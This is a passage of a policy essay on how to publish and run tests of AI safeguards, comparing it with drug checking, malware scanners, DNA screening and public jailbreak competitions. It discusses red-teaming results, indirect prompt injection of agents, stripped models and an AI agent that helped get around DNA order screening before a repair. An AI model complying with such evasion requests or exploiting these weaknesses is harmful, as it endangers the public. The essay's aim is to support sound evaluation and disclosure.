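| What the reader wants | To avoid being poisoned | To harm other people | To avoid causing harm or being blamed for it |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly the reader | Other people | Customers, the public and the organisation itself |
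| What a strong result suggests | Take less, or none | This model is worth using | This model is useful but needs good safeguards |
| Whether anyone can fix the product | No, but the reader can discard it | The developer can fix a hosted model; nobody can fix copies already downloaded | The organisation can change models or add its own filters |
| How common and severe the harm is | Fairly common, usually one person at a time | Rare, but one success could harm many people | Minor failures are common and serious ones rare |

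The main difference is that a drug user wants to avoid the harm that a check reveals, while an attacker wants to cause it. Clients in Vancouver were much more likely to plan a smaller dose when a test strip detected fentanyl, because of the drug's potency. An attacker who learns that a model is unusually good at virology has a reason to use it.

Weak results also have opposite effects in the two settings. A drug user may become less careful after hearing that a pill is mild, whereas an attacker may give up after reading that a model's advice is unreliable. Evaluators could not keep high scores secret by publishing only low ones, because readers would soon work out that a missing score was a high one.

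Some people don't fit this contrast. Some drug users want strong drugs, so a dealer might advertise a good test result. And attackers want to avoid being cheated. Someone who pays for a useless criminal chatbot is in much the same position as a festival-goer who has bought plaster of Paris instead of drugs. A public test could warn both of them, but both could then buy something that works.

Another difference is that the healthcare worker at the English festival could give advice that appealed to a client's own interest in staying alive. A laboratory that publishes a model's score cannot add advice that would make an attacker less dangerous, because the attacker and the laboratory want opposite things.

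The scale of the harm matters even if nearly every reader responds well. A drug checking service that makes 95 clients more careful and five more reckless has probably done some good, since each client mostly risks one life. Suppose instead that an AI evaluation leads 9,999 readers to take precautions that prevent ten deaths in total, but raises one other reader's chance of killing 50,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. Expected deaths rise by 40. If that chance rises by only 0.01 percentage points, expected deaths fall by five. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart by surveying typical readers.

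AI testing has one advantage over drug checking, which is that the developer of a hosted model can repair a weak safeguard for everyone, whereas a chemist who finds a dangerous pill can't change the pills still in circulation. So a published safeguard test can reduce harm even if every attacker who reads it tries to exploit the weakness, provided that the repair works and comes soon enough.

### What still carries over

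The drug studies are evidence that a service connected with a dangerous activity need not draw new people into it. Surveys about drug checking have found no clear increase in the number of users, and most of the naloxone studies had similar results. This is some reason to doubt that every published evaluation draws in new attackers. Boko Haram's members, for example, were already fighting a war when they first heard of chatbots. But deciding to take ecstasy is very different from deciding to attack people, and Zawahiri said his enemies' warnings got him interested in biological weapons. One recruit like him could also do far more harm than a hundred new ecstasy users.

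A more useful lesson from drug checking is that people respond most to unexpected results. If attackers respond the same way, a report confirming that Grok has weak safeguards will change little, because Grok already had that reputation. AISI's result with GPT-6.2 Astra contradicted the institute's own prediction, so it is more likely to have changed the behavior of people who attack or defend networks.

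Evaluators could estimate in advance how surprising a result will be by asking forecasters to predict it, as happened with Active Site's trial. The forecasters would need to include people who know little about AI, since a result that experts expect may surprise a member of a criminal forum.

Market monitoring also carries over, but the samples would come from a different source. Drug checking services learn what is on sale by pooling the samples that clients bring in. AI testers could instead examine the jailbreaks, models with their safeguards removed and criminal chatbots that people advertise, and notice when a much more capable one appears. Defenders would then know what attackers can buy, which they can't learn from laboratory tests of the newest hosted models.

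Results from AI checks would need to be handled differently from those of drug checks. The Dutch authorities could name the pink Superman pills on national television because hardly anyone wants to take PMMA. A similar broadcast naming the most capable stripped model would advertise it to people who want one. The developers, hosting sites and police who could act on the finding don't need a broadcast to learn of it.

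The disputes over naloxone and needle exchanges also show why researchers need to measure behaviour. Legislators had heard of parties where people took opioids because somebody had brought naloxone, while harm-reduction workers knew clients whom it had saved. Neither kind of story, however persuasive, could establish the net effect, and the first large statistical studies contradicted each other. Researchers who study the effects of AI evaluations should expect similar disagreement, and should keep the data and publication dates so that others can repeat the analysis, which Alexeev could not fully do.

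Researchers should also measure effects other than the harm an intervention is meant to reduce. If Packham had counted only HIV diagnoses, needle exchanges would have looked like a clear success. A developer that counts only misuse of its own model could likewise overlook other harms.

A good comparison may be possible only for a short time. By mid-2017, every American state had widened access to naloxone, so no state without such a law was left for comparison. Evaluators who want to compare models with and without published results have to arrange the comparison while some results are still unpublished.

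### Organisations that choose a model

The comparison with drug checking works best for a hospital, bank or school that is choosing a model for its staff or customers. Such an organisation doesn't want its chatbot to explain how to make explosives. If a test shows that a model would do so, the organisation can choose another model, add a filter or limit who may use the chatbot.

Downloaded models offer an especially close parallel to drug checking. A small company that downloads a modified copy of a model may not realise that somebody has removed the safeguards. A test would reveal this, much as a chemist can tell a client that a powder is not the drug they expected.

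A company that has built its software around one AI model, or signed a long contract, may keep using the model after it fails a test, just as drug users may keep using a drug they can't afford to replace.

Risk compensation is a real possibility here, because a good safeguard result makes a model seem safer to deploy. Suppose a bank switches to a model that gives half as many dangerous answers per thousand conversations. Reassured by the test, the bank opens its chatbot to the public, and the number of conversations triples. The total number of dangerous answers rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the test was accurate and the new model is better. The bank might also stop checking conversations and so notice fewer of the failures.

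Researchers could test whether organisations behave like this much more easily than they could study attackers, because organisations have no reason to hide which models they buy. Researchers could give safeguard results to a random half of a group of buyers, then record which models buyers in both halves chose, how widely they deployed them and whether they kept their own monitoring.

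## Running a checking service that attackers may also use

A checking service replies to whatever a user submits, so an attacker can submit an attempt, learn that it would fail, change it and ask again. A published report doesn't allow this because it gives every reader the same information. People who run malware scanners, screen DNA orders or detect machine-written text have already faced this problem, and companies that run public jailbreaking competitions now face it too.

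### How repeated answers help an attacker

A failed attack can cost money, alert the target or lead to an arrest, and testing in private removes most of that risk. Suppose that 5% of an attacker's attempts would get past a defence, and that each failure carries a 20% chance of arrest. If the attacker keeps trying in earnest:

chance of success before arrest = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

An attacker who could test attempts on an exact copy of the defence would use only one that worked, so the chance of success would approach 100%. Real checkers seldom match the defence that closely, and the defence may change between the test and the attack.

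How much an attacker can learn from an AI testing service depends on what the user submits. In SecureBio's private evaluations, the user submits a model and SecureBio supplies the questions. An attacker could learn from such a test that a model is still good at virology after its safeguards are removed, but not whether a particular plan would work. If the user instead submits a jailbreak and the operator tries it on several models, an attacker could learn which models it works on before using it.

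Attackers can also rehearse directly on the models, as Boko Haram's members did. A checking service helps them beyond this if it spares them the risk of a ban or gives them access to unreleased models. If it also graded the answers, novices would gain the most, because they struggle to judge answers themselves.

### Malware scanners and Scan4You

A malware scanner runs a file through many antivirus programs and reports which ones flag it. People use scanners to check suspicious attachments, but a virus writer can use one to check whether a new virus would be detected. The Hacker News (2018) compares Scan4You, a criminal scanner that hackers used to check their code before launching it, with the legitimate service VirusTotal.

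Scan4You differed from legitimate scanners mainly in how it handled uploaded files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, legitimate scanners share these files with the antivirus community and tell their users so. Scan4You promised anonymity and no sharing. A virus writer who tests a file on a legitimate scanner therefore also gives it to antivirus developers. Thousands of people used Scan4You even though it charged a fee, so the sharing rule probably did deter criminals from using legitimate scanners.

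Scan4You operated from at least 2009 until 2016. One customer tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from American shops. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer connected the scanner directly to Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses.

In May 2017, police arrested Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, the two men accused of running Scan4You, according to SecurityWeek's *Operator of Counter AV Service Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. A jury convicted Bondars a year later, and the court found a loss of $20.5 billion when it sentenced him. That figure doesn't measure how much damage Scan4You added, since some of its customers would presumably have found another way to test their malware.

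An AI testing service could copy the sharing rule by sending every successful jailbreak to the model's developer. An attacker who used the service to test a jailbreak of a hosted model would then shorten the jailbreak's useful life. The rule wouldn't protect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also has drawbacks for honest users. A company that uploads a suspicious document to a scanner shares any confidential information in it, and a researcher who submits a jailbreak may lose control of unpublished work.

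### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each order with a list of controlled sequences. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free service whose designers assumed that somebody may probe it. The service compares orders with its list in encrypted form, and suppliers never see the full list. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that the encrypted comparison also stops anyone from mining the list as a guide to dangerous sequences.

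For each order, the supplier gets a decision ("accepted", "alert" or "denied") and an explanation that refers only to controlled sequences that are already public. SecureDNA also limits queries to the speed at which a supplier could plausibly make DNA, which should hardly affect honest suppliers but makes it impractical to reconstruct the list through repeated queries.

SecureDNA can record which controlled sequences have turned up and which supplier asked about them, without learning which customer placed the order. If most suppliers joined, these records could reveal a pattern across several companies that none of them would notice alone. The service could then alert the suppliers or the police.

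Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders and found 30 false alarms, or about one in 5,000. They estimate that, if used worldwide, the system would wrongly refuse about four orders a day, compared with about 50 legitimate requests for controlled DNA. Scientists who need controlled DNA can use an exemption token, a digital permit that their institution's biosafety officer approves. These figures come from the system's designers, but they suggest that a service can give attackers little information without refusing many honest customers.

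Screening software can also have weaknesses. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer describes a confidential project, begun in late 2023, in which researchers found that the software could miss dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers worked with four DNA suppliers to develop patches. The researchers published their findings in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the patches.

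The researchers withheld some of their data and code because it could still have helped someone find other weaknesses. They gave this material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that sorts it into tiers by potential hazard. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the programme wouldn't depend on yearly funding.

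This arrangement lets other scientists repeat the work, which complete secrecy would have prevented. Reviewing requests takes time and expert staff, though. That is manageable for one paper but could be much harder for a service that handles thousands of requests a day.

### The Grover detector

Grover, a language model from 2019, could both write fake news articles and detect them. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that Grover could distinguish its own articles from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that researchers should release strong generators publicly, because the generator was the best defence against its own fake articles.

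The same detector could also help a propagandist. If it catches 92 of every 100 fake articles, somebody with a copy could discard those 92 and publish only the other eight, which the detector would miss. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the Grover team found a milder version of this effect. The Grover articles that remained after filtering were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

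At first, researchers had to email the team to get the larger versions of Grover, but the team released them to everyone several months later. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Zellers, one of its creators, suggested that reviewers could in future study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to release a potentially dangerous one. A vote would decide who gets a copy, but nobody could see how people used the copies. An operator that kept the detector on its own servers could record what people submitted and retrain the detector on the articles it missed.

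### Gray Swan's public competitions

Gray Swan, which publishes safeguard scores, also pays members of the public to get past AI models' safeguards. The company reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in its event of November 16–27, 2026. They got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts, but only 1,179 people (about a quarter) succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The company's first event, in 2024, had 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts.

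Participants did not know which model they were attacking. In an earlier competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the website gave each participant a different random set of names for the models. This was meant to stop people from favouring particular models, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to know which product a successful attack works on. The protection is only partial, because *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reports that some attacks worked on several models.

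Gray Swan says that its challenges train people. Its *Proving Ground* describes a weekly series as a "training regimen" for its prize competitions. Its *Agent Red Teaming* offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model, and the company had hired more than ten contractors from among the participants (Gray Swan, 2025). In October 2026 it redesigned the platform to make it more accessible to "people of all backgrounds" (Gray Swan, *Latest News*).

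It is less clear how much people learn by taking part. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants saw the model's response immediately and made about four attempts for each one they submitted for judging. This repeated feedback should help an attacker improve, yet the success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the event. Participants may still have been learning, because new tasks arrived in stages and people could move on to harder targets. The tasks also involved hijacking AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, code or web pages, which may be poor practice for getting advice about weapons.

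Defenders get far more of the data than the public does. Gray Swan shared the attacks on each company's models with that company and gave the full set to AISI and CAISI. It published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen, after checking that they did not work on any closed model in the competition. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own tests, and Reflection is co-sponsoring a later Gray Swan competition to improve its own models and safeguards. Gray Swan sells a filter it says it trained on attacks from its competitions, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the competitions help defenders.

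None of this shows that the data made models harder to break. In a spring 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The lower rate of 2.8% in November 2026 could reflect better safeguards, but the models, tasks and participants had all changed. A developer could test whether the data helps by training one version of a model with the competition's attacks and another without them, then asking new participants to attack both. To measure the effect on participants, Gray Swan could test newcomers on the same models before and after a competition.

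Even if the competitions train a few attackers, they could still reduce misuse. Suppose that five of the 4,508 participants want to do harm, and that practice raises each one's chance of success from 10% to 30%. That adds one successful attack on average. If another 1,000 attackers who did not take part each have a 10% chance of success, developers could offset that extra attack by using the competition data to lower their chance to 9.9%. The numbers are invented and leave out attackers who use open-weight models, but they show how slightly reducing many attackers' chances of success can outweigh a large benefit to a few.

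### Choosing who may use the service

An operator could accept anyone, as Gray Swan does. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and it would be hard to identify such people in advance, so a restricted programme may leave them out. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that AI companies' programmes for outside researchers have too little funding and independence and represent only part of the research community. Researchers outside these programmes may fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they test its models.

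A checking service has more reason to restrict access to a test when the test is more dangerous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends setting levels of access according to each tool's risk. NTI also wants operators to balance security against fair access. A checking service could follow this advice by letting anyone ask whether a downloaded model still has its safeguards, but accepting jailbreaks related to biological weapons only from approved researchers.

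Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify their customers, refuse those under sanctions and look for suspicious patterns over time. Looking for suspicious patterns is important because some attackers would pass an identity check. For example, the virologists with military links whom Anthropic found using Claude might have had genuine qualifications.

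These checks are hardest on independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. They also cause delays, which could be especially harmful in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, suggests that a proposed system of controls might have restricted much of the early research data on the virus.

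### Limiting and delaying answers

Limiting how many submissions each account can make leaves attackers less room to rehearse. If each variation of an attempt has a 1% chance of working, a limit of ten submissions instead of 100 cuts an attacker's chance of finding one that works from 63% to about 10%. But ten accounts with a limit of ten each still allow 100 submissions, so the limit works only if the operator can tell that one person controls them all.

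The same limit would make honest testing much less effective. Participants in Gray Swan's November event sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, a tester with ten attempts would have a 25% chance of finding a weakness. Against GPT-6.1 Terra, ten attempts would have about a 3% chance. SecureDNA can set a limit that hardly affects honest suppliers because they can only make DNA so fast. Red-teamers have no such natural limit, though a hospital choosing a chatbot might need only a few tests a year.

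An operator could also give less detailed answers. A single score for 100 submissions would show a buyer roughly how safe a model is without revealing to an attacker which submission worked. The operator could send the details to the developer, who needs them to repair the model, and give everyone else only the score. Independent researchers would then find it harder to check whether the operator had graded their work correctly.

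Delaying results slows an attacker's trial and error. If each result took 30 days, ten rounds of testing would take ten months, and the developer of a hosted model could fix a weakness before the attacker learned of it. Delays would also hurt honest users with deadlines. A company that planned to launch a chatbot next week would have to postpone the launch or go ahead without the result.

### Keeping records

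An operator that keeps no records can't tell whether its restrictions are working. Useful signs of trouble also have innocent explanations, so the operator would have to investigate before banning anyone:

| Failure | What the records might show | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker rehearses an attempt | A user submits many variations of something that failed and leaves as soon as one succeeds | A developer is testing a repair |
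| An unsuitable user gets approval | The submissions don't match the stated purpose | The research has changed direction |
| Someone gets round the limit on requests | New accounts continue where a blocked one stopped | Students are working on the same exercise |
| Someone tries to discover the service's private tests | Submissions cover the whole subject systematically | A researcher is measuring the service's error rate |
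| The answers are too detailed | Users quickly correct whatever the last answer identified | Developers are using the answers as intended |
| Somebody steals stored jailbreaks | A staff account downloads far more than its work requires | The operator is moving its files |
| The operator misses a threat | An alert sits for weeks without a review | A reviewer dealt with it by phone and forgot to record it |

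An attacker who submits only one request, under a real name and with a plausible purpose, may leave no suspicious pattern. Someone who downloads the checker and runs it privately leaves no records with the operator.

Detailed records could help investigators after an attack, but they also reveal what honest researchers are working on, and a store of successful jailbreaks would attract thieves. The operator could delete the text of a jailbreak once the developer has received it, while keeping the account name, time and result. For DNA orders, Baum and colleagues propose that several trusted authorities each hold part of the key to old records and release it only after a catastrophe.

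### Reporting threats

An operator needs to decide in advance what it will report to the police. Anyone who tests dangerous capabilities has to ask for dangerous help, so an alarming request alone doesn't show bad intent. A better rule might require other evidence, such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials, and review by a trained staff member. If the operator published the rule, attackers would learn what to hide, but researchers would also learn what they can safely submit.

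The rule has to be strict because attackers are probably rare. Suppose again that five of Gray Swan's 4,508 participants want to do harm, and that an automatic alarm flags four of them along with 1% of the honest participants. That makes 49 people, 45 of them innocent. If the operator reported all of them, police would investigate about 11 honest people for every attacker, and other researchers might reasonably decide not to use the service.

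## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

Someone with a test result has to decide which parts to publish, who should see the rest, and how long to wait. Publication may cause some attacks and prevent others, so one way to decide is to estimate and compare the two numbers.

### A simple model

The attacks that publication causes depend on five things:

added successful attacks = would-be attackers × share who see the result × share who would not have learned it otherwise × rise in the chance of an attempt × chance of success

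The attacks it prevents depend on two:

prevented attacks = attacks expected without publication × share stopped by the fixes it brings

Suppose that 1,000 people would consider using a certain model for a serious attack. A tenth of them see the published result, and a fifth of those would not have learned it any other way. The result makes each of these 20 people 5 percentage points more likely to try, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds:

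1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01

Publication therefore adds a hundredth of an attack. Suppose also that 2% of the 1,000 would have tried without it, with the same chance of success, so that 0.2 successful attacks would have happened anyway. Whether publication helps then depends on the fixes:

| Share of expected attacks that fixes stop | Attacks prevented | Attacks added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
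| 10% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 fewer |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.008 more |

The bottom row might describe an open-weight model, since nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. All the inputs are invented.

A fix counts as a benefit of publication only if it would not have happened otherwise. If a developer repairs a safeguard after a private report, the repair is not a benefit of publishing that report later.

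The choice of audience can also change the answer. In the bottom row, the evaluator could send the result only to the hosting sites and DNA suppliers that can act on it. If they make the same fixes, and the result leaks to only 0.1% of would-be attackers instead of reaching 10%, disclosure adds 0.0001 attacks and still prevents 0.002.

The first formula leaves out people who would have attempted an attack anyway but are more likely to succeed because of the result. A safeguard ranking may do more to help these people than to attract new attackers. In the example, 20 people would have tried without publication. Suppose a tenth of them see the result, and a fifth of those learn something new that raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds another 0.008 expected successful attacks, so the fixes would have to stop 9% of expected successful attacks instead of 5%.

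### Which inputs are unknown

Nobody knows how many people would consider such an attack or how often they would succeed. Fortunately, these two numbers matter less than they seem to. If the people whom publication attracts are as likely to succeed as the others, both numbers appear on each side of the comparison and cancel out. For the simpler version of the model, that leaves:

share that fixes must stop = share who see the result × share who would not have learned it otherwise × (rise in the chance of an attempt ÷ usual chance of an attempt)

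With the same inputs, this is 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.05 ÷ 0.02) = 0.05, or 5%.

An evaluator could roughly estimate the first factor by searching criminal forums for mentions of earlier results, and the second by checking what is already public. The third is much harder to estimate, because nobody has measured how much a published AI result changes the chance that a reader attempts an attack. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7 (3^√3). The fixes might then have to stop anywhere from under 1% to about a third of the expected attacks.

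That range is very wide, but it is still enough to decide some cases. An evaluator who expects fixes to stop half of all attacks should publish, and one who expects no fixes and no other benefit should not. Between those cases, the model is mainly useful for identifying which estimate is worth improving. For a hosted AI model, that is often the share of attacks stopped by fixes, which the developer can partly measure by repeating the test after a fix.

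Severity also matters, because the attacks that publication adds may do more or less harm than those it prevents. If the added attacks do three times as much harm on average, the fixes in the first example must stop 15% of expected attacks instead of 5%. That difference could arise if a report on biology attracts a skilled group while the fixes stop mostly crude attempts. If publication mainly attracts novices who can do little damage, the required share falls below 5%.

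Evaluators have good reason to start with a small audience when the possible harm is severe and the estimates are poor, because they can publish a withheld result later but can't take back one that is already public. However, any attacks that publication would have prevented can still happen while they wait.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The inputs also differ between parts of the same report. A working jailbreak might give an attacker a reason to act, but the number of questions in a test does not. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore recommends an audience for each item in a report on biological risks. The first tier is the public. The second is a trusted network that can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. The third is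 limited to those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes a government agency. An asterisk marks items whose audience may depend on the result.

| Item | Usual audience | What the advice covers |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | What the test is meant to find out |
| Scientific domain | Public | The general field, and sometimes the subfield |
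| High-level methods | Public | The type of test, with one example question for a benchmark |
| Methods of public benchmarks | Public | Full details |
| Participants | Public | Their expertise in biology and experience with AI |
| Models tested* | Public | Names, with an exception for some vulnerable models |
| Example tasks* | Public | Harmless examples only |
| Method of analysis* | Public | Enough detail for readers to assess the numbers |
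| Main findings* | Public | Accuracy and overall risk level, before and after safeguards |
| Results on public benchmarks | Public | Full results |
| Limitations | Public | Problems such as bias, low statistical power or doubtful generality |
| Full threat models* | Trusted network | Exactly who might attack and how; mostly private for the gravest threats |
| In-depth methods | Trusted network | Sensitive or proprietary methods and data |
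| Detailed interpretation* | Trusted network | What the results imply about real harm |
| Model enhancements* | Trusted network | Extra training or tools that made the model more capable |
| Specific vulnerabilities* | Private | How to exploit a particular model |
| Training data | Private | The data that improved a model's score in biology |
| Private datasets | Private | Test material that is not already public |

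The most contentious advice is about naming models. The Frontier Model Forum wants reports to avoid drawing "undue attention" to especially vulnerable models, such as one that is good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards. But it makes an exception for models already public, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. That reason applies mainly to hosted models. Elsewhere in the same document, the Forum advises against disclosing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if doing so could significantly increase biological risk, and it makes no exception for public models. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness in a popular chatbot could therefore cite the document to justify either disclosing it or not.

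Under the tiers, evaluators should also keep a result that reveals an exploitable weakness from the public until the developer has fixed it. They may share details more widely after the fix or after a set time, such as the suggested 12 months. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a result private forever by never fixing the problem. But 12 months is a long time in this field, and by the time a buyer learned of the weakness, the model would often no longer be the obvious choice.

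Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details are then less hazardous and outsiders need them to check the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. Since that level is already public, readers could come to treat a thin report as a sign of danger without learning anything new from it.

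The Forum's member companies helped develop the tiers, and they have a commercial reason to keep unflattering results out of the news. The advice may still be right, and much of it favours openness, but because of this conflict of interest, someone other than the developer should have a say in whether a particular weakness is too dangerous to publish.

### What outsiders need to check a claim

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, designed with the reports' readers in mind, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers how a report presents a test but does not assess the quality of the test itself.

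STREAM's main argument is that a safety claim deserves little trust if nobody outside the company can examine the evidence for it. A low score, for example, may mean that a model lacks an ability, that the testers did a poor job of drawing it out, or that safeguards blocked the answers. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which. STREAM therefore asks for the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the techniques that testers used to get the best performance. It also asks what score would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, how people did on the same test, how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant.

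Many of these details matter a lot to readers but are of no use to an attacker. Suppose a developer treats a score of 40% as dangerous and reports that its model got 30%. If the test had 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the model's true ability could well be above the threshold. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4 points, and the claim that the model is below the threshold is much stronger. Publishing the number of questions has practically no effect on the chance that someone attempts an attack, so there is no security reason to leave it out.

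McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries to show why readers shouldn't simply trust a company's own tests. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Companies sometimes mislead the public about safety, though these cases don't show that AI developers are doing so. An honest developer also benefits from a standard that lets it prove it is honest.

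STREAM and the Forum's tiers agree on much, including example questions, human baselines and limitations. They disagree most clearly about how much to publish on the methods testers used to get the best performance out of a model. STREAM calls for a sufficiently detailed description in the public report, whereas the Frontier Model Forum would share such details only within the trusted network, because they could help attackers get the same performance. The Forum acknowledges that many experts would rather publish them. As one compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. Readers could then judge whether the testers had made a serious attempt, but could not repeat their work.

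When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the independent body instead of the developer. This works only if the body has enough access and time to check the developer's claim. AISI, for example, could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final version of GPT-5.5. The statement would be more useful if the body described what it examined and what it could not.

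### Keeping test questions back

Questions are harder to publish than statistics, because developers might train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). The roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models still answered most of the questions that they identified as having a possible harmful use.

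Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that it was important to hold the data back because models overfit to widely distributed tests. If a fifth of the questions leaked and a model memorised the answers, a model that would otherwise score 50% would score 60% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%). Readers might conclude that models had become more dangerous, even though the increase came entirely from memorised answers.

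SecureBio keeps a separate set of questions that it never shares with anyone outside, and regularly compares each model's scores on that set with its scores on the shared questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions has probably seen them.

Outsiders can't judge the quality of a test's questions if all of them are secret. Publishing even a small random sample would help a lot. If a tenth of the questions were flawed, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one flawed question (1 − 0.9^20). The single example in the Forum's tiers would have only a 10% chance of being flawed if it were chosen at random, and less if the evaluator chose it for its quality. The evaluator would have to remove hazardous questions from the sample, and should say how many it removed.

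Government institutes have taken a similar position. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain why they designed a test and which uses of a model the test's results apply to. As AISI summarises it, the Canadian institute favours maximum transparency but would withhold dangerous datasets and insights into jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and contamination of the tests.

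### A weakness corrected before release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of the fix-first rule. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one without its biology classifiers. In one test, SecureBio asked an AI agent to get around the screening of DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request before release, even without the classifiers. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested this way refused only 2.1%.

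| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| October 30 | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes its findings |

The updated version refused every request on the test, which was again run without the classifiers. With the public product's full safeguards, the model had refused every request all along. The weakness was therefore in a second layer of protection, which matters if somebody gets past the classifiers with a jailbreak or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer.

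Publication on December 2 can have added very few attacks by revealing this weakness, because the version with the weakness was never on sale and the report doesn't include instructions. Publication also didn't prevent attacks by causing the repair, which OpenAI had already made. The benefits were less direct. Other developers learned that a new model can lose a safeguard its predecessors had, and customers and regulators learned that the outside test had led to a repair. OpenAI also has more reason to act quickly next time if it expects SecureBio to publish.

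The evidence for the repair is fairly strong but narrow. SecureBio repeated the test itself instead of relying on OpenAI's word, but a score of 100% on one test doesn't prove the model would refuse similar requests in other forms. The published report also covers the model's capabilities, which the repair did not remove. Without any biological safeguards, the model scored 69.8% on the same screening test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. An attacker could infer from this that the underlying ability is there, although the earlier model's score had already made that clear.

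SecureBio's rules help explain why the weakness became public. Developers can see its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio withholds material it considers hazardous and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. That disclosure is especially useful because readers can't see the missing material to judge for themselves.

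The timetable worked because OpenAI needed only a week to supply a new version and had not yet released the model. If the repair had taken three months, OpenAI would have had to either delay the release or rely on the classifiers alone, and SecureBio would have had to either publish an unfixed weakness or leave customers uninformed.

### A public version and a full one

FAR.AI faced a harder choice with its ranking of safeguards, because the models were already on sale. Before publication, Timm and colleagues shared an unredacted report with AI companies so the companies could correct errors and improve their security. The published version named the models and gave the overall results but left out operational details. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers of frontier models and established security researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation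 and intended use.

FAR.AI published its results on July 29 without waiting for companies to fix the problems. The results describe the models as they were in the week of July 13, so companies had little more than two weeks to respond to the final results. FAR.AI should perhaps have withheld the names of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro until their makers had fixed the problems, according to the stricter passage in the Forum's tiers, but it was right to name them under the exception for public models. Neither passage strictly applies, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology in this ranking, and those are what the tiers are about.

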